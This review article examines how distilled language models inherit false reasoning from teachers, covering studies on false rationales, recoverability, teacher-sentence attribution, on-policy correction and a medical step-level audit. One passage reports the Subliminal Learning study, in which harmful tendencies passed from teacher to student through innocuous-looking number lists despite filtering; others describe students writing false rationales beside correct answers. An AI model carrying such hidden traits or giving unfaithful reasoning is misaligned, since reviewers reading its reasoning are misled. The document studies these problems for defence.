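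One passage lists a man's jobs with dates, and the question asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The true rationale labels the relation between the two jobs "during" and cites his post at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A false rationale gives the wrong relation and the wrong fact but is followed by the same correct answer, the museum.

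Bhambri and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on three reading datasets. CoTemp QA has questions about overlapping events, like the one above. MARCO has real Bing search queries, and bAbI has simple artificial stories. The researchers also trained a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on CoTemp QA. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

| Dataset and student | No rationale | True rationales | False rationales |
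|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

False rationales gave the higher score in three of the seven comparisons, by up to 11 points, and true ones did in the other four, by up to 8 points. Whether a rationale was true therefore had no consistent effect on accuracy.

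However, in five of the seven rows, the student with no rationales beat the student with true ones. These students could mostly answer by reading the passage, and the truth of a rationale can't matter much if the rationale isn't helping. The clear exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where true rationales raised the score by 23 points and false ones by 17. Even there, the starting score was only 3.4%, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form.

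The students' reasoning, however, was much less accurate after training on false rationales. Students trained on true rationales named the category of a new question correctly 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 3% to 22% for those trained on false ones. In the most striking case, Qwen3-1.7B trained on false rationales answered 95.2% of the bAbI questions correctly but never cited the right facts.

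Training on true rationales didn't make the students' reasoning reliable either. On bAbI, 71.5% of one student's responses had a right answer but a faulty rationale, and only 22.6% got both right.

Some of the details are hard to interpret. On MARCO, students trained on false facts cited the right passage more often than students trained on true ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen3-1.7B), which simple copying would not produce. The paper also claims that the correctness of the rationale is independent of the correctness of the answer, because a statistical test on the students trained on false rationales found no significant link. The test values were 0.34 and 2.93, both below the threshold of 3.84. But the second is fairly close, and failing to detect a link doesn't prove that there is none.

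#### What readers thought of the rationales

Bhambri and colleagues then compared four kinds of true or presumably sound rationale on CoTemp QA: DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of it, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of it, and the rule-built rationales. For every student but one, R1's reasoning produced the highest accuracy. The rule-built rationales produced the lowest.

The study also recruited 100 people and split them into four groups of 25. Each group saw five examples of one kind of rationale, and the participants rated statements from 1 to 5.

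| | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Rule-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mentally demanding (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The text that trained students best was therefore the text that people found hardest to read. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use one kind of text for training and show users another. The study measured how clear the rationales seemed but didn't test whether readers could spot errors, which matters because a false rule-built rationale has the same tidy form as a true one.

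#### Long reasoning with wrong answers or altered digits

The same pattern appears with long mathematical reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored only 3.2% lower when trained on long rationales that ended in wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. Randomly changing digits in the rationales also did little harm, although it made much of the arithmetic false. Shuffling or deleting whole steps did far more damage. The student evidently learned from how the steps followed from one another and went back to check earlier work, and could do so even when the arithmetic was wrong.

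This helps to explain why Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from filtering out wrong answers.

### Why accuracy survives, and why the text is still unsafe

The loss for one example has two parts, −log P(r | q) for the rationale and −log P(a | q, r) for the answer. Suppose someone picks false rationales at random. Once the student has the question, such a rationale gives it almost no further information about the answer, so

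P(a | q, r) ≈ P(a | q)

and the student can make the second part small by ignoring the rationale and answering from the question. Nothing comparable happens in the first part. To make that small, the student has to reproduce the false rationale. Training thus produces a model that writes something false and then answers correctly without relying on it.

A false rationale does more harm when the answer in the training data depends on it. The shuffled rationales placed before the answer are an extreme case, if the copying explanation is right. A teacher's mistake partway through a calculation may be another case, since the final answer follows from the wrong number. Errors in long rationales do less harm for a different reason. The student has usually seen a lot of mathematics before distillation, and part of what it learns from the teacher is to work longer and check more.

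If a student's accuracy holds up after unverified rationales are added to its training data, those rationales may be good enough for a system that shows only answers. If people will read the reasoning, though, the accuracy score is no evidence that the reasoning is sound. The bAbI student would score 95.2% on an accuracy test and still mislead its readers about the relevant facts every time.

### Weaknesses that correct rationales carry

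Even if every false statement were removed from the training data, the student would still take over some of its teacher's faults. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) studied how badly a model copes when its reasoning has gone off course, a weakness that doesn't appear in the training text.

Their recoverability test starts with a question the model can solve. They cut off the model's own correct reasoning partway through, insert the opening of its reasoning about an unrelated question, and let it continue. The model passes if it reaches the right answer to the original question. For example, they insert a paragraph about carbon dating into the model's work on an equation with a square root, and the model has to drop that topic and solve the equation.

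Across 15 open models, the average pass rate was 74.9% on mathematics questions that all of them could normally solve. Ordinary test scores were a poor guide to how often a model recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

To see whether students inherit this, Li and Goyal used three teachers with similar benchmark scores: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. They trained Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on each teacher's rationales, keeping only the rationales that reached the right answer. The students did about equally well on MATH-500. But from the 300th training step onwards, AM-Thinking's students recovered significantly less often than the others, so they had inherited a weakness despite the filtering.

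Li and Goyal attribute the weakness to the style of the reasoning. That is plausible, but they chose which rationales to keep based only on the final answer, so some false steps may have remained. The interruption in the test is also cruder than anything likely to occur in use, so a model that can drop a paragraph about carbon dating might still build on its own misplaced minus sign.

Further training can repair the fault. When Li and Goyal applied reinforcement learning to AM-Thinking's students, recovery rose by between 15.3 and 28.9 points and caught up with that of the other teachers' students, while benchmark scores rose by between 5.4 and 7.6 points. Li and Goyal suggest that copying exposes a student only to successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning also exposes it to attempts that go wrong, but they haven't tested this explanation.

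#### Biases and hidden traits

A student can also learn its teacher's biases through ordinary training. If the teacher's rationales repeatedly make the same unfair assumption about a group of people, the training loss rewards the student for repeating it. A filter that checks only the answers will keep those rationales as long as their answers are right.

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. They repeated the experiment with a teacher whose earlier training had made it prone to harmful answers. Its students picked up some of that tendency from number lists, and also from step-by-step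 solutions to mathematics problems, even after filters had removed wrong answers and anything visibly harmful.

The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, or a very closely related one, and generally not otherwise. A small adjustment that makes the student's text more like the teacher's also tends to make its other behaviour more like the teacher's when the two models share their starting parameters, but not when they are unrelated.

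Most distillation from a large model to a small one doesn't meet this condition, because the two have different base models. The condition is met when a developer fine-tunes a model for a specialised task and then uses it to teach another copy of the same model, as in Lee and colleagues' main experiment. The developer then can't rule out a hidden trait by reading the rationales, and has to question first the teacher and then the student about matters unrelated to the task. Choosing a teacher from another family reduces the risk, although its reasoning may be harder for the student to learn.

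### When the student follows its teacher and when it falls back

A distilled student's behaviour can come from its teacher or from what it already did before distillation. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to tell these sources apart. They have the distilled student answer new questions, then calculate the probability that each of three models assigns to each sentence of its answers: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. They define a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long sentences do not score lower merely because of their length.

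The comparison sorts sentences into four groups. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how it works.

| Group | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher sentence | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.75 | The student took it over from the teacher |
| Student sentence | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | The student fell back on its earlier behaviour |
| Boosted sentence | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.80 | Both could write it, and training made it more likely |
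| Shared sentence | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | Training changed nothing |

Liu and colleagues applied this to three open student models on competition mathematics and hard science questions. Teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average, so the students did not usually revert outright to how they wrote before training. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the students analysed the question and planned what to do. Boosted sentences made up a larger share later on.

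For two students of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, teacher sentences were more common in correct responses and boosted sentences were more common in incorrect ones. Training seems to have amplified some of these students' own habits, not all of them good. For the remaining student, LIMO-v2, boosted sentences in the later part of its reasoning were instead more common in correct responses. It had trained on only about 800 examples, meant to bring out what it could already do.

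This is a correlation, and question difficulty may explain some of it. On easy questions, it may be easier for a student both to imitate the teacher and to answer correctly. Teacher sentences can also be false, because they are defined only as sentences to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the student did before training.

Liu and colleagues used the finding to select training data. For each question, they had several rationales from the same teacher and kept the one with the most teacher sentences. Compared with picking at random, this raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 1.7 to 2.5 points across four teacher-student pairs. But longer rationales tend to contain more sentences of every kind. In the one pair where they checked this, picking the longest rationale scored 57.9%, compared with 56.2% for picking at random and 58.7% for their method. Length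 alone therefore accounts for perhaps two-thirds of the gain.

The method may be more useful for diagnosis. When a student writes something false, a developer can compare the probabilities that all three models assign to the sentence. If the teacher also assigns it a high probability and the old student didn't, the error is probably inherited, and the developer can look for its source in the training data. If the old student assigned it a high probability and the teacher doesn't, cleaning the data is unlikely to help. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

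### Training choices that limit the damage

#### Teaching the student to correct wrong rationales

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) addresses students that answer from the question and ignore the rationale. Its method, CoPeD, trains the student on two tasks. In the first, the student receives a question and writes a correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the second, it receives a question, an erroneous rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", and must write a correct rationale. The teacher, GPT-3.5-turbo, supplies the correct rationales and erroneous ones that resemble them but end differently.

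CoPeD also gives some examples more weight than others. If L_r is the student's loss on the rationale and L_a its loss on the answer, the weight falls as this quantity rises:

L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|

That expression equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example counts for less if the student finds either its rationale or its answer hard to predict. Xie and colleagues intend this to reduce the influence of unreliable rationales, but the weighting measures how familiar the text is to the student, and false text that is familiar would still get full weight.

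With LLaMA2-7B as the student, accuracy on held-out questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 58.5% with ordinary distillation to 69.8%. With Mistral-7B the gain was smaller, from 72.5% to 75.2%. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge which answers the LLaMA2 student's rationales supported. The share supporting the student's own answer rose from 67.9% to 78.5%, and the share supporting the gold answer rose from 54.5% to 67.9%.

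Those judgments concern whether the text and the answer agree, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. CoPeD also labels a rationale correct when the teacher's answer is correct, so it misses every error that the answer filter misses. Xie and colleagues report that the student still has trouble telling whether a rationale it has just written is right.

#### Teacher feedback on the student's own attempts

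On-policy distillation starts from the student's own attempts, so training covers the mistakes the student makes. The student writes a response, and the teacher either scores each token, as in the later stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, or corrects the text for the student to train on.

In *CausalOPD*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) used the correcting version as a baseline for a more elaborate method. They tested it on diagnosing faults in building ventilation systems, diagnosing respiratory illness and judging insider-trading cases, three tasks where the reasoning matters as much as the conclusion. The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was Qwen3.7-max, which is more than ten times larger. They counted a response's path as correct only if every step passed a check.

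| Training method | Correct path | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 26.3% | 37.6% |
| Copying the teacher's rationales | 52.6% | 68.2% |
| Reward for a correct conclusion only | 48.1% | 70.5% |
| On-policy, teacher corrects the response | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| Reward for correct steps, whole response | 64.4% | 77.1% |
| CausalOPD | 83.2% | 88.6% |

Averaged over the three tasks, on-policy correction scored about 7 points higher than copying for paths and 5 points higher for conclusions. Most of the gain in paths came from the legal task, where the score rose from 45.7% to 62.2% on a test of only 278 cases. The gain in paths was about 2.5 points on each of the other two tasks.

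The row for rewarding only the conclusion is a reason for caution about Li and Goyal's result. That training produced more right conclusions than copying did, but fewer correct reasoning paths. Reinforcement learning on final answers may teach a student to recover from a distraction, but it rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer as much as sound reasoning.

On-policy correction makes the teacher's judgment more important because new corrections arrive continually during training, whereas an ordinary dataset of rationales can go through outside checks beforehand. If the student makes an error that the teacher shares, the correction leaves it in place.

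#### Supervision at the first wrong step

CausalOPD adds a rule that correction should begin at the first error, because later steps often go wrong as a consequence and correcting all of them teaches the student little about the cause. To find that error, the teacher looks for the first step that contradicts a written body of knowledge about the task, marking each step as verified, violated or unresolved. Training keeps the verified steps before the error and rewards the student for better continuations from that point. In the magnet rationale, the opening claim that magnets attract some metals would stay, and the new attempts would start at the false claim that magnets do not attract roofing nails.

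Training first corrects the student's errors in identifying the evidence, then those in the mechanism, and then those in the conclusion. After each round the student writes new responses, so the next corrections address its current mistakes.

Among responses with a correct conclusion, the share with a confirmed reasoning error was 19.1% after copying, 15.7% after on-policy correction and 4.4% after CausalOPD. Starting the correction at a randomly chosen step gave only 41% of the benefit of starting it at the first wrong step.

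The written knowledge also mattered. When Zhang, Wang and Liu had the teacher judge steps from its own knowledge instead, correct paths fell from 83.2% to 60.7%, about the level of ordinary on-policy correction. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a student can avoid some of its teacher's faults, because the standard for a correct step comes partly from outside the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter students even had a higher share of correct paths than their teacher, which reached 67.8% on the same questions without training or the knowledge base.

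The method requires people to write the rules and keep them up to date. The student must also fill in a structured form for each step, naming its evidence and the rule it applies, so the results may not carry over to free prose. Zhang, Wang and Liu acknowledge that their checks certify only the knowledge that people have put into the system. The teacher still proposes the corrections and applies the rules. Its judgments about which step first went wrong matched separately prepared reference solutions in 97% to 98% of cases, but for the ventilation task, experts produced those references by correcting the teacher's own drafts.

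#### Matching the teacher to the student

A small student sometimes learns less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one, a finding researchers call the capacity gap. Choosing a teacher closer to the student's level may therefore be another useful precaution.

Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for the gap on tasks where distillation reliably helped. When they compared Qwen2.5 teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, the gap appeared on eight of eleven tasks, with the smallest students doing better under the weaker teacher. When they compared a teacher that wrote short rationales with one that wrote long ones, it appeared on only two of ten. Most results came from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the exact counts could easily change.

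When one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students did as well as the other teacher's students or better, regardless of student size. This was mainly because the better teacher solved more of the training questions, so more of its rationales passed the answer filter. On the two tasks with the largest difference, it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many examples. Most of its advantage disappeared when Kajitsuka and colleagues used only questions that both teachers had solved.

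Before any training, they recommend a quick check that compares the accuracy of the teacher and the untrained student on the task after giving each a few worked examples. Distillation usually helped when the gap was more than 30 points, but it didn't help reliably on three tasks where the gap was 20 to 30 points. If distillation does help and one teacher is clearly better at the task, they advise using that teacher.

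This advice is about the students' accuracy. Kajitsuka and colleagues didn't grade the students' reasoning steps, and a teacher of the ideal size can still pass on false beliefs and poor habits. When two teachers produce equally accurate students, a developer could choose between them by running Li and Goyal's recoverability test on both teachers and grading a sample of each student's reasoning by hand.

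## Auditing the student's written reasoning

To grade a student's reasoning, someone has to check whether each statement it writes is true. Developers rarely do this, because testing accuracy and calibration takes much less work. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

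Both measures assess only the answer. A rationale for a four-option medical question may make a dozen claims about symptoms, mechanisms and excluded diseases, but the scoring checks only the chosen letter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps in a model's reasoning feed into later ones, and reports that most false steps play no part in deriving the final answer. Multiple choice hides more errors, because a model can write down the wrong structure for a molecule and still pick the right option. An error is more likely to produce a wrong answer in a contest problem with a numerical answer.

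A well-written response still needs to be checked. *From Small to Large* (2026) prints two Qwen models' responses to the same medical question. The responses have the same length, form and confident tone, but they differ on one anatomical fact, which makes one answer wrong.

### The medical audit

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, tested how distillation affects the correctness of a student's reasoning. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write rationales for training questions from MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They gave the 1,273 test questions to the teacher and to the student before and after training. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on rationales from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B.

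For the audit, they took one rationale per question from each model and split it into steps at its numbered items, or at its paragraphs if it had no numbers. A large language model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step separately. It saw the question, the options, the correct answer and that one step. Its instructions were to ignore tone and confidence and to label the step correct, false or uncertain. The step error rate is

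false steps ÷ (false steps + correct steps)

so uncertain steps don't count.

| | Student before | After, DeepSeek as teacher | After, weaker teacher | DeepSeek itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | 78.8% | – |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | – | – |
| Steps judged correct | 7,081 | 4,058 | 4,749 | 5,700 |
| Steps judged false | 3,117 | 4,113 | 3,312 | 1,194 |
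| Steps judged uncertain | 997 | 791 | 809 | 301 |
| Step error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% | 41.1% | 17.3% |

The training succeeded by the usual measures, but Kimi now rated half of the steps it gave a verdict on as false. When Jiang and colleagues compared the two versions of the student question by question, the share of false steps had risen by an average of 16.1 points, with a 95% interval from 14.5 to 17.7.

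The rise came from both more false steps and fewer correct ones. False steps went up from about 2.4 per rationale to 3.2, while correct ones went down from 5.6 to 3.2. The distilled student wrote shorter rationales, and most of what it dropped was true. Some of the dropped text may only have restated the patient's details, so the percentages probably overstate how much worse the rationales would seem to a reader. But the reader still sees more false statements than before, in a shorter text.

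Most of the large improvement in the student's answers came from close votes. On 196 questions, the correct option came second among the untrained student's 64 answers, and after training it came first on 123 of them. A shift from, say, 28 votes to 34 is enough to move it into first place. Across all the questions, the average share of votes for the correct option rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%, and accuracy on a single answer from 72.9% to 76.3%.

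### New errors or inherited ones

The student's step error rate rose from 30.6%, whereas simply copying its teacher's errors should have lowered it towards the teacher's 17.3%. The 17.3% comes from the teacher's rationales for the test questions, but the training rationales had passed an answer filter and were probably at least as accurate.

Qwen3-14B, the weaker teacher, had a step error rate of 31.5% on 500 of the test questions in a separate part of the study, so its rationales were probably much less accurate than DeepSeek's. Yet its student produced fewer false steps than DeepSeek's student did.

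This second comparison is shakier than the first. Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit on 500 questions with two smaller judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B. GLM's figures were 17.3% for DeepSeek's student and 15.6% for the weaker teacher's student, while Hunyuan's were nearly equal, at 26.0% and 26.4%. The evidence that a stronger teacher does more damage therefore comes mostly from Kimi's judgments. According to all the judges, DeepSeek's student wrote a larger share of false steps than DeepSeek did.

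Most of the additional errors therefore look new. A plausible explanation is that expert-sounding medical rationales are full of specific claims, and the student learns to write such claims without knowing enough to get them right. Jiang and colleagues describe steps that point towards the correct option but overstate an association or rule out a disease for a false reason. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) argues more generally that fine-tuning on factual examples teaches a model how to answer, but also pushes it to make claims beyond what it knows. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes something similar outside medicine. A 600-million-parameter student, trained to summarise articles using a reasoning teacher's outputs, acquired the teacher's specificity but not its fidelity to the source.

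Jiang and colleagues say they have not identified the full cause. But if this explanation is right, cleaning the training rationales further won't help much.

### Right answers, hypotheses and early commitment

On 784 questions, the student's rationale that Kimi judged reached the right answer both before and after training. The step error rate on these questions rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who collected only the student's correct responses, perhaps to train the next model, would still collect many false statements. On the 207 questions that the student got wrong both times, the rate rose from 49.4% to 74.8%.

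Jiang and colleagues also used keywords to sort the steps by purpose. The share of false steps rose from 31.1% to 61.8% among those that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, and by about 16 to 20 points among the other kinds. This would be alarming, since a doctor might use such a model to think of possible diagnoses.

However, Kimi had the correct answer, so it may have marked a sensible hypothesis as false only because it was not the correct diagnosis. When Jiang and colleagues hid the answer and told Kimi not to penalise considering alternatives, the error rate for hypotheses rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the question-by-question difference could have been chance (p = 0.071). The overall error rate still rose, from 28.8% to 46.2%. The evidence that reasoning got worse overall is therefore much stronger than the evidence that hypotheses did.

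#### Did the student decide first and justify afterwards?

Another possible explanation is that the distilled student picks an option immediately and then makes up support for it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had each model write a full rationale and noted the option it finally chose. They then cut the rationale off before the first step, after the first, after the second and so on. At each cut, they added the words "The answer is (" and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

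| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual choice before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Lowest probability of that choice along the way | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Average step at which the choice became settled | 1.35 | 1.69 |

A choice counted as settled once it led the next option by at least 50 percentage points and stayed ahead from then on. On every measure, the distilled student's choice settled later and fluctuated more, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

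Still, 0.64 is far above the 0.25 expected from random guessing, so the student often leaned heavily towards its final answer before writing any reasoning. The test also doesn't establish that the written steps caused the later changes in its answer.

#### Words of caution

Hedging words such as "may" and "likely" are of some help in finding the weak steps within a rationale. A hedged step was about 24 points more likely to be false than an unhedged one, both before and after training. But the overall amount of hedging barely changed with training (0.40 to 0.42 on the study's measure), while the error rate rose by 20 points. A reader could therefore hardly tell from the amount of hedging that the distilled student was making more errors.

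### Where the pattern weakens or disappears

| Student and test | Accuracy | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 (medical) | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
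| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

The first two rows use the student trained on MedQA. On MedMCQA, it showed the full increase in false statements with no gain in accuracy. The larger Qwen students had smaller increases than the 8-billion-parameter one, but the increase didn't shrink steadily with size.

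There was no clear change on ARC-Challenge. Its questions need only short explanations closely tied to the answer, and the student already knew most of the material. On GSM8K, 8.8% of the teacher's steps were false, a higher rate than the untrained student's, so copying the teacher could explain part of the rise in the student's false steps.

Mistral-7B improved on both counts. It was the weakest student at the start, and it seems to have gained competence from the teacher as well as style. The improvement in its steps is less secure than its gain in accuracy, because the share of steps that Kimi left uncertain rose from 0.1% to 14.9%. If all of those were false, the improvement would disappear. But the improvement is consistent with the CausalOPD experiments, in which ordinary copying also improved the reasoning of a student that started out weak.

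Jiang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when checking a short answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked and the student can imitate an expert without having the expert's knowledge. This conclusion fits their results, but they reached it after seeing which cases broke the pattern.

### How far to trust the audit

The claim that half the steps were false depends heavily on the judge.

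| Judge | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Steps left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% | 4–9% |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 6.9% | 61–69% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% | 67–76% |

Every judge put the models in the same order, but the two smaller judges left most steps unlabeled. Hunyuan marked fewer steps as false after training (217, down from 264), and its error rate rose only because the number of steps it marked correct fell even faster. If all its uncertain steps were true, the rise would be a quarter of a percentage point. For Kimi, the rise is about 18 points whether the uncertain steps are all true or all false. The smaller judges' results are therefore weak evidence that the error rate rose, and the estimate of how much it rose depends on Kimi alone.

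Some simple algebra explains how judges can disagree so much about the level and still agree about the direction. Let *e* be the true error rate, *s* the share of false steps a judge catches, and *f* the share of true steps it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose *s* is 0.87 and *f* is 0.10. A true rise from 10% to 20% would be measured as a rise from 17.7% to 25.4%. Both measured rates are too high and the difference is too small, but the direction is right. The comparison can mislead if the judge treats the two texts differently. If confident prose in the second text raised *f* to 0.20 and nothing else changed, a constant true rate of 10% would appear to rise from 17.7% to 26.7%.

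Tone did affect GLM, whose gap between the two versions of the student was 14.3 points without the instruction to ignore tone and 7.7 with it. To test whether style also misled Kimi, Jiang and colleagues turned the original student's steps into flowing prose and the distilled student's into numbered outlines. The gap remained, at 26.1% against 47.7%. But Kimi did the rewriting, checked that the content was unchanged and then judged the result, so the same blind spot could have affected all three stages.

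They also split the text in other ways. When they used the same rule to split the student's text from before and after training into pieces of a few sentences, the error rate rose from 60.1% before training to 77.5% after. The rate still rose with training, but the untrained student's rate was double what it had been under the earlier split, only because each piece now contained more claims. A step error rate means little without the rule that defined a step, and rates from studies that split text differently are not comparable.

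#### What the clinician's review adds

A clinical expert reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rates were 27.4% for the student before training, 40.7% after, and 2.4% for the teacher. Most of the errors the expert flagged were substantive medical falsehoods.

Jiang and colleagues do not report how many of the 150 steps came from each model. If it was 50 each, the standard error of the 13.3-point difference between the two versions of the student is

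√(0.274 × 0.726 ÷ 50 + 0.407 × 0.593 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.094

or 9.4 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −5 to +32 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. Even if the expert had spent all 150 steps on the two versions of the student, the result would not have reached the usual 5% threshold. A reliable test of a difference this size needs roughly 200 independent steps from each version. The human result could therefore be chance when taken alone, although the student's distance from its teacher is too large for that.

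The review isn't fully independent of the language models either, because Jiang and colleagues used a stratified sample and reweighted the expert's labels to match the judge's overall rates. No second clinician read the same steps, so we can't tell how much of the result reflects one person's strictness.

No other group seems to have published a replication or a critique yet. *MedGuideX* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Its 9-billion-parameter model, trained on decision rules from clinical guidelines, recovered 62.8% of the reasoning steps that clinicians had written for a set of cases, while GPT-5.0 recovered 50.8%. Physicians also compared the two models' rationales blind on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly, and the paper reports that the trained model's reasoning was better. These results don't contradict the medical audit, because the trained model was compared with a different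 model rather than with itself before training, and because a rationale can cover every important step and still add false ones.

This recipe likely made Qwen3-8B's medical reasoning less truthful, but the evidence doesn't establish that half of the steps were false.

### Step-level checks in other fields

Other researchers have compared final answers with reasoning steps in law, finance and medical arithmetic. Their work shows how much faulty reasoning can go undetected when only the answers are scored. It doesn't show how much distillation adds to the problem, because they tested general-purpose models instead of comparing a student before and after distillation.

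*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 multiple-choice questions about US civil procedure, each with the relevant rules supplied. GPT-4o chose the right option on 73.7% of the questions, but it got both the option and every reasoning step right on only 44.5%. Most flawed steps were misreadings of the rules or the facts.

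A language model did that grading, and its definition of a flaw included true but irrelevant statements. On the full set, it graded 72.5% of the answers from a related model, GPT-4-turbo, as right and 41.7% as right without a flaw. When people graded GPT-4-turbo on 30 of the questions, the gap was much smaller, at 60% and 50%. Thirty questions are too few to be sure, but the automatic grading may overstate how often right answers come with flawed reasoning.

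*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines medical calculations such as estimates of kidney function. The original test accepted any final number within 5% of the right one, and GPT-4o scored 62.7%. When Wang and colleagues also required the correct formula, patient data and arithmetic, the score fell to 43.6%. They also tightened the tolerance for rounding, so not all of the drop reflects bad reasoning. A big advantage of their approach over the medical audit is that a judge can compare a formula or a blood-test value with a reference instead of relying on its own medical knowledge.

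Financial reasoning is also well suited to this kind of audit. *FinChain* (2025) compares each intermediate step with a worked solution and separates calculation errors from misuse of a financial rule. *RiskReason* (2026) tested eleven model configurations and found consequential errors in applying rules despite strong overall accuracy. It also describes the opposite case, in which a model got the central figures right but failed because it described events in the wrong format. An audit that counts such failures as reasoning errors will overstate how common those errors are.

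### Running an audit

#### Sampling and splitting

The developer should randomly select questions of the kind the system will face and give the same ones to the student before and after distillation. Without the earlier results, the developer can't tell what training changed. Auditing the teacher on the same questions helps separate inherited errors from new ones. One rationale per question is enough for a first audit, because reading ten for one question would teach the developer little about how the student handles the others.

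The auditor then needs to split each rationale into steps by a rule fixed in advance. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) has the model begin each step with the word "Step", which makes the steps easy to separate. This suits a system that will use that format anyway, but otherwise the auditor would be grading text that users never see. The comparison is worth repeating with a second splitting rule, as Jiang and colleagues did.

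#### Judging each step

The judge should decide whether the step contains a false claim, ignoring tone, and should be allowed to answer "uncertain". Developers should choose a judge from outside the teacher's and student's model families, since related models may share mistakes. Hiding the correct answer in at least part of the audit shows whether the judge marks down reasonable alternatives.

The instructions also have to cover errors that recur. The PULSE protocol counts a false claim again each time a later step repeats it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, penalises a step for repeating an earlier error only if the step uses the error to eliminate an option or reach a conclusion. It labels that step with the cause of the original mistake. The second rule takes more work, but it keeps one false belief from looking like several.

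False statements that the student later retracts are harder to score. For example, a student might write that magnets don't attract roofing nails, then correct itself two sentences later. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) points out that such a rationale is arguably true as a whole even though it contains a false statement, and that penalising every false statement might suppress useful self-correction. The simplest solution is to label the statement false, mark it as retracted, and report the error rate with and without retracted claims. A judge that sees each step alone can't tell which claims were retracted, so someone has to check the flagged steps in context.

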